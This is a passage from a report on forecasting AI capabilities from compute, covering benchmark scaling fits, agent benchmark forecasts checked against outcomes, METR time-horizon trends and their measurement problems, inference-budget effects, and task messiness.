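| 10 | 1.60 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.28 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 97% |

The loss falls by the same proportion in every row, but accuracy climbs from 2% to 65% across just two rows. Researchers call a jump like this emergence, and here it comes entirely from the shape of the second curve.

It is hard to predict the fourth model's score from the two smallest models alone. If M were 1.0 instead of 1.1, the second model would score 0.8% instead of 1.8%, and the fourth would score 45% instead of 65%. On a 200-question test, the second model's change is from about four right answers to two, which luck could easily produce. Prediction is harder still because, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes, the result of the sigmoid step is sensitive to the settings of the fitting procedure.

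The method can be very accurate with enough data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a loss curve and a sigmoid for each of 17 tasks, averages the predicted scores, and rescales the average to match a wider benchmark called CORE. For a model left out of every fit, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865.

### Averages and single tasks

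That prediction was for an average, which is easier to predict than the score on a single task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the two-step method on models of 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It fitted the curves to weaker models only and compared the predictions with the scores of stronger ones. For average scores on large collections of tasks, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were typically off by 6 percentage points.

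Performance on single tasks was much less regular. More than half had prediction errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had far larger errors. A likely reason is that scoring only the model's top choice weakens the link between loss and accuracy, an argument cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). A model can double the probability it gives the right option without scoring any higher if a wrong option is still more probable.

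Averaging across tasks hides this irregularity. If models master each of 50 tasks abruptly, but at 50 different amounts of compute, the average score rises only 2 percentage points at a time. The average is then easy to extrapolate, but it is little help in predicting when models will manage a particular task.

Epoch AI also found that the method works only after models have made some progress on a benchmark, because low scores are little help in predicting a steep rise. Krajewski and colleagues, whose formula predicts benchmark scores directly without first predicting loss, found the same limit and used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their average error on larger models ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

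### Many model families on one scale

Different developers get different results from the same compute, so a single curve relating compute to capability is unreliable across all models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) addressed this by measuring each model's capability from its existing test scores. They collected about 100 public models and looked for a few hidden dimensions behind the scores. In their main analysis, which covered 77 models and eight benchmarks, one dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation and three explained about 97%. They interpreted these three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

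Their model has two parts:

S = θ · log C + ν

logit(accuracy) = w · S + a

S is a model's position on the capability dimensions. The constants θ and ν are specific to a family of models that one developer trained in a similar way, while w and a are specific to the test and are the same for every family, so the gain from compute depends on both the family and the test. The differences between families are large. A tenfold increase in compute raised the general ability score by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family.

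Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict performance on four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. Typical errors were 11 to 35 points, depending on the task, when they predicted from raw training compute, and 6 to 11 points when they predicted from the capability scores. In May 2024 they published predictions for future models, which held up well on 20 models released by September.

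Ruan and colleagues used the capability scores of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row instead of a single answer. The typical error was about 1.5 points, compared with about 6 on a second collection, AgentBoard. Both predictions relied heavily on scores from a programming test. A pattern that held for short questions therefore also held for longer sequences of actions, although the study tested this on very few held-out models.

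The method requires a new model's scores on ordinary tests before it can predict anything else about that model. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to predict a 2026 model's scores from compute first, with an assumption about how efficient future model families would be. The results are therefore good evidence that scores on one test predict scores on another, but weaker evidence that compute predicts either of them years ahead.

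### Changes of set-up that break a trend

Lourie and colleagues give the main evidence against predictability. They found 18 of 46 tasks (39%) predictable. They used standard tasks and training data, so odd choices are unlikely to explain the irregular results on most tasks.

The figure slightly understates how well the two-step method works, though. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because such a rise is difficult to extrapolate. A forecaster who fits a sigmoid can predict scores on some of these tasks if the models' scores have already started to rise.

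To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure loss on a common set of validation text. Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a data set called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when they measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

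Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and show three where the trends differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the other group's results, which covered a wider range. More models would fix this shortage of data. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better techniques may overcome the other difficulties too.

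Krajewski and colleagues got good predictions by keeping the training recipe fixed, so their result mainly applies to developers who control the recipe and can often predict their next model's score. Predictions are less reliable when an outsider combines results from several laboratories, and most public forecasts come from outsiders.

### Making a test easier to see the trend

A newer method, introduced in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), makes a benchmark gradually easier until even small models that would otherwise score zero get some answers right. The hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out. In a third version, a stronger model that has the solution influences each word the tested model writes. The hint level H is 0 for the original test and rises with the amount of help.

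They then fit one formula to all the results. Leaving out the constants that set its highest and lowest values, it is

logit(accuracy) = β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃

This is close to an experiment on level and slope. A hint makes a problem easier, so H works like a negative complexity score. The formula has no product of log C and H, and this assumes zero interaction, as in Jones's formula for Hex boards. The assumption held up reasonably well. A given amount of help was equivalent to roughly the same multiple of compute whether accuracy was low or high, though this was clearer for some combinations of models and hints than for others. With the first two kinds of hint, the joint formula missed the measured scores by about 3 points on average, compared with a little under 2 points for curves fitted separately.

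Using the third kind of hint and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced its error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21-point error is not typical of the ordinary method, because the researchers focused on the cases that are hardest for it, where some models score zero and others do not.

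Hints vary only one kind of difficulty, which is how much of the solution the model has to find alone. The problem still has a clear goal and a single correct answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest applying the method to long agent tasks, where a constant exchange rate between help and compute would be more surprising.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

Models with the same training compute can get very different scores because of tuning after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore estimates the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. It fits the score as a sigmoid function of log compute, placed so that about 98% of models fall below the curve. This keeps the curve close to the top scores while ignoring a few outliers.

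The data came from thousands of models with public weights. The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked whether about 98% of the next period's models also fell below it.

| Test | Content | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Stable |
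| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. This is limited evidence for forecasting, because the periods after the first lasted only three months each and the study checked the boundary only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. It therefore tested whether a given amount of compute still yields the same score and did not test predictions for larger models. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the target share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a measure that also counts how far scores lie from the boundary,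 the sigmoid did about a fifth better.

A longer check used 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. Nearly all of them still scored below the old boundaries, except in mathematics. The mathematics boundary rose mostly at high compute, which made it steeper, so a forecast from the old curve would be too low by a growing margin as compute increased.

Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Models of the same size can differ in training compute, since a developer can train a small model on more text. Better training methods can teach a small model to solve mathematics problems, but factual knowledge seems to require a large one.

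Leaked test questions could also raise mathematics scores. To check for this, the researchers compared 90 models' scores on AIME, a 2025 mathematics competition, with their scores on an older test. Models released after the competition did not do significantly better on it than expected from their scores on the older test. But this check can only detect leaks from the competition, so it doesn't rule out leaks from MATH, whose problems have been public since 2021.

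### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably one reason why the mathematics boundary moved, and it has its own compute trend. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested two formulas for it:

R = R₀ + B · log(C / C_ref)

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. In the first formula, the score rises linearly with log compute and has no upper limit. In the second, it levels off towards a ceiling A. The researchers trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much compute.

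Over the first 200 steps, the formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, the mathematics-only version stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed version levelled off on several tests and the straight line increasingly overestimated it. A modest change in the training data had changed which formula worked, and this could not be predicted from the good fit up to step 200. The paper shows mathematically that both formulas approximate the same process over a short range, so a close fit there is weak evidence for either.

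Average scores and mathematics scores followed the predictions well, while scores in coding and planning deviated more. Earlier work, including *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, checked its predictions on new questions of the same kind as the training questions, which is an easier test.

Outside mathematics, even the direction of change was hard to predict. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on the Qwen model and Google's Gemma on many other tasks. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour some of the approaches it already has. On a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model's average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Under this explanation, a model improves on another task if the favoured approaches also work there, but gets worse if the task needs a suppressed one. In that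 case, more compute of the same kind may not help.

### Forecasts for agents in early 2026

All these results come from comparing curves with data that already existed or that the researchers produced themselves. A dated public forecast is a stricter test. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made one in February 2025, after comparing six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from training compute or from a model's release date. The other four first predict either a general capability score like that of Ruan and colleagues or the model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and then use a sigmoid to convert it into a benchmark score.

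For the backtest they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the best models in the next one. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Input | Direct | Through Elo | Through capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For leading models, the best method used release date instead of compute, probably because a release date reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Across all models, compute was the better single predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. But there were few leading models to predict, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

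For their actual forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, partly because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. The forecast therefore depends on compute only indirectly, through the assumption that compute and algorithms keep improving at their past pace.

The forecasts covered three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that human experts get 1. One forecast was for agents with a simple set of tools, and another was for the best published set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up, so changing the set-up nearly doubled the score without any change to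 the model.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports benchmark results as of the end of 2025, along with median forecasts for the same benchmarks from an earlier survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | Pimpale and colleagues, best set-up | Median survey forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
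| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The actual results are the best reported ones, so the fair comparison is with the forecast for the best-set-up agents. That forecast was 6 points too high for software problems and 16 points too low for hacking. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had results only from agents without much tuning, and they warned that their forecast might be too cautious. It was far too cautious, although the actual figure covers only five of the seven tasks. They expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, and it did so about a year earlier. That date is within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast.

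On each of the first two benchmarks, the survey forecast and the statistical forecast were wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI suggests that people guessed low on Cybench partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, but this can't explain why the statistical forecast was also too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the statistical formula set the maximum score at 100%. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, so the highest achievable score is lower, but it doubts that this alone kept scores near 80%.

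A single Elo trend therefore gave a useful forecast for one benchmark and poor forecasts for the other two. All three benchmarks consist of technical computer work that is scored automatically. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that models trained to use more inference compute might progress faster than their data implied.

### Progress ahead of most forecasts

By late 2026, forecasts were usually proving too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and the forecasters with the best record in geopolitics underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

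Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the logit scale, progress during 2026 was three to four times as fast as Todd's forecast implied for the years up to 2030, so Todd underestimated the rate of progress as well as the level. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

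Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd mistakenly thought in raw percentages. Todd now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as one from 10% to 20%. These gains are also nearly equal on the logit scale, at 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20.

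These were personal judgements, so they don't test any particular compute formula, but they do show that a forecaster can misjudge the slope even within a single orderly benchmark. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but respondents did much worse outside benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

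People have also expected too little transfer in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, partly out of a belief that hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, might be a poor guide to original mathematics.

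## Task length forecast from compute in software work

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a trend in them ends once models solve the test. Task length has no such ceiling, which makes it attractive to forecasters. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the time horizons of AI systems on software tasks and charts them against release dates. The resulting trend is probably the most used in AI forecasting. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, both AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart closely.

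The chart leaves compute out. Anyone who reads it as a compute forecast needs a further argument that growth in compute drives the trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight. The method has four steps:

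1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable times, it estimates the length.
2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
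4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the task's length and h the 50% horizon. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the logit scale the curve becomes a straight line, logit p = β · (log h − log t).

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The logits are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Each fourfold increase in length lowers the logit by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, so the slope β is 1. The 50% horizon h is two hours, and the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes. With a shallower slope of 0.77, the same two-hour system would have an 80% horizon of only 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than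 50% horizons, the range these two cases span.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

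In the level-and-slope formula, log t takes the place of the complexity score D. If β differed between weak and strong systems, length would change the slope as well as the level. METR compared its usual fit with one that uses a single β for all systems, and the single-β fit predicted held-out tasks better. A given increase in the log length of a software task therefore seems to lower the log-odds of success by about the same amount for weak and strong systems, although the data may be too noisy to show a modest difference.

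### The trend and its revisions

The first version of the chart ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), or about every 7 months. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, corrected or removed some old ones, and re-estimated the trend. The table gives doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR published them. The first row reuses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

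| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 165 days on METR's old task set and every 131 days on the new one, which means it grows by a factor of 4.6 or 6.9 a year. Most of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated growth rate can therefore shift noticeably even between two largely overlapping sets of software tasks chosen by the same organisation.

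The midpoint of the revised doubling times for models since 2023 and since 2024 is 110 days, or about 3.6 months, which is nearly twice as fast as the original trend. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

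The forecast depends heavily on which of these trends continues. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take another 3.8 doublings. Systems would get there in spring 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2028 at the original rate. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

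One forecast based on the trend soon looked too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra (whose Biological Anchors model was discussed earlier) predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came weeks later. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

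### When the hardest tasks run out

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a system succeeds half the time to estimate that length, and it has few long ones. The revised set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Once a system solves most of these, the data hardly limit how long its 50% length could be. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Cotra's median of 24 hours is above that limit, so the original test can't determine how far off it was.

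Near the end of the range, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, despite the better performance. This is because failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public research-engineering tasks.

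The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest task estimates are probably too high, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The times also depend on who does the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that, on tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

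Most of these errors affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. If every recorded task length were double the true one, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would still be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final figures. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

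Errors in the recorded times are more serious if they vary with task length. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. An error that varies with task length may also have affected results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too low, which would make older models look worse and growth look faster.

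A different criticism is that doublings in task length do not all represent the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than the original.

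Nguyen and Fithian's curve is a good reason not to treat doublings as equal steps, but it doesn't explain the acceleration, because progress sped up on the part of the scale where the curve makes doublings harder. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, mostly by crossing the flat stretch of the curve. That took 21 months, or about 6 months per doubling. Over the next 14 months, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, or 3.4 months per doubling. Even with the lowest plausible figure for Opus 4.6, each doubling took just under 5 months.

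### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supply the missing link to compute. They assume that the time horizon H depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by a factor A for the efficiency of the algorithms:

H = F(A · C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own, E. In a slightly changed notation, the second assumption is

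dA/dt = k · A^(1−φ) · E^λ

where k, φ and λ are positive constants. Because φ is positive, ideas get harder to find: as A rises, the same experiments improve it by a smaller percentage. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, k · E^λ / A^φ. This rate can stay constant only if A^φ grows as fast as E^λ, so A settles into growing λ/φ times as fast as E.

The last piece is F. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the other assumptions, this implies that a given percentage increase in effective compute always produced the same percentage increase in the horizon, so F was a power law with some exponent γ over that period. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a developer's total compute, then both grow at the same rate g, and the horizon grows at the rate

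g_H = γ · (1 + λ/φ) · g

The coefficient of g is constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. At that value, using ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ widely in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. A single exponent fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the horizons levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. It explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between the families, and 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. Unlike METR's chart, this test separates the effect of compute from the passage of time.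 But they inferred most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, and they don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Systems would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because systems reach higher reliability later and more of the progress therefore happens during the slowdown. For example, an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind. It would take 16 months to reach the current 50% horizon at 7 months per doubling, and 32 months at half that speed.

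Several of the assumptions could fail, most importantly that compute alone limits research on algorithms. This rules out AI speeding up AI research by doing more of the work. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, but adding AI labour could make a much bigger difference. In a review of internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own benchmark index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of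 the evidence that METR considered most useful.

If METR is right, horizon growth can change a great deal while compute growth stays the same, and a slowdown in compute might delay progress less than the model predicts. The model also assumes steady horizon growth, but recent doublings have taken about half as long as the average in the 2019–2025 data. Even the 2029 date for one-month tasks, which assumes no slowdown, now looks late, because systems that started from 12 hours in February 2026 would reach such tasks in early 2028 at the old rate. The proportional rule may still hold for a developer whose research is limited by compute, but the constant estimated from past data is no longer a safe guide to its future value.

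### Converting a capability index into hours

Because long tasks are scarce, some forecasters estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates this index from results on many benchmarks, giving each model one score and each benchmark a difficulty. When a benchmark becomes too easy for new models, harder ones can replace it. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that the scores have no unit, such as hours, that means anything outside the index.

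Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe the two scales in a way that suggests how to connect them. The index I rises roughly in a straight line with log compute, and the horizon is a power of compute:

I = u + v · log C

log H = w + γ · log C

Solving the first equation for log C and putting the result into the second gives

log H = w + (γ/v) · (I − u)

A fixed number of index points should therefore correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A forecaster fits this relationship to models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, then uses it to estimate horizons for models that have only an index score.

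The error grows outside the range of the fitted models because a mistake in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. Suppose the last well-measured model scores 150 and has a horizon of 8 hours, and the fitted line doubles the horizon every 3 points when the true figure is 3.5. The line will then overestimate the horizons of models that score above 150, and the overestimate will grow with the score.

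| Index score | Horizon from the fitted line | True horizon | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 hours | 8 hours | none |
| 165 | 256 hours | 156 hours | 1.6 times |
| 180 | 8,192 hours | 3,043 hours | 2.7 times |

Doubling the distance squares the error factor. A standard statistical interval would widen to allow for this, but only by assuming that the relationship stays linear. METR's tasks can't be used to check that assumption above 16 hours, where they give no reliable horizons. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, horizons rise quickly for a small gain in ability, so a line that relies heavily on models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes would be too steep for longer tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the index are far too long for real research work.

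### How the inference budget changes the trend

All these horizons also depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% horizon on the institute's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This sevenfold increase required no extra training compute, because the models were the same.

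A fixed token cap cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, both on its own tasks and on METR's. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, an agent that could complete the attack on a larger budget would fail, as would an agent that couldn't complete it at all.

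A larger token budget raised newer models' time horizons by a larger factor than older models', so the cap affects the horizon's growth rate as well as its level. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's figures for the leading models, for example, are 2 hours at the low cap and 14 hours at the high one. If a hypothetical older model went from 30 minutes to 90, the horizon would have grown fourfold (2 doublings) from that model to the leading ones at the low cap, and just over ninefold (3.2 doublings) at the high cap over the same period.

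AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months on these tasks with the 2.5-million cap. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling time of 2.9 months. Both rates are valid because each describes progress under a different budget. The low cap may suit a company that wants cheap answers, while someone assessing what a well-funded attacker could do needs the high one.

Extra inference compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The effect of the cap therefore depends on the environment, and a correction worked out for hacking could be badly wrong for medicine.

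The same problem applies to a trend in training compute. With B for the inference budget, the simplest formula that allows for AISI's result is

log H = a + b · log C + e · log B + f · (log C × log B)

so the gain from each unit of log C is b + f · log B. If f is positive, a tester who raises the cap will measure a steeper return to training compute. AISI compared models by release date, and newer models differ in their algorithms as well as their compute, so its data don't give a value for f. But Krajewski and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between training compute and the number of attempts on programming problems.

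Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.45 is specific to the inference budgets used to produce the scores in their analysis, and their measure of a developer's compute excludes inference. If growth in training compute slows after 2028 but tokens keep getting cheaper, users could still give each task a larger inference budget, and AI systems could keep completing longer tasks in practice.

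## Tidy and messy tasks within METR's tests

The tasks behind METR's trend are tidier than most paid work. Each has a clear goal, a program scores the result, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. To find out how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness by counting the ways each resembles untidy real work. They then compared AI progress on the tidier and messier halves.

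### The messiness score

Two contractors and a researcher went through the 104 tasks in the two harder parts of the task set, leaving out the ones that take people only seconds. They checked each task for 16 factors and gave it one point for each factor present. Six of the factors are:

- Limited resources. The agent may get only a few guesses, or a few queries to a program that checks answers.
- Irreversible mistakes. A fairly weak human would have more than a 20% chance of making an early mistake that permanently lowers the best score still available.
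- Difficult counterfactuals. An agent that is trying to speed up a computer system can't easily tell whether a slowdown came from its own changes or from something else.
- Implicit requirements. A language model that takes a minute to write each token might satisfy every written instruction and still be useless.
- No means of checking. The agent has to do real work to find out whether its answer is right.
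- Opponents. Another program actively exploits the agent's weaknesses.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

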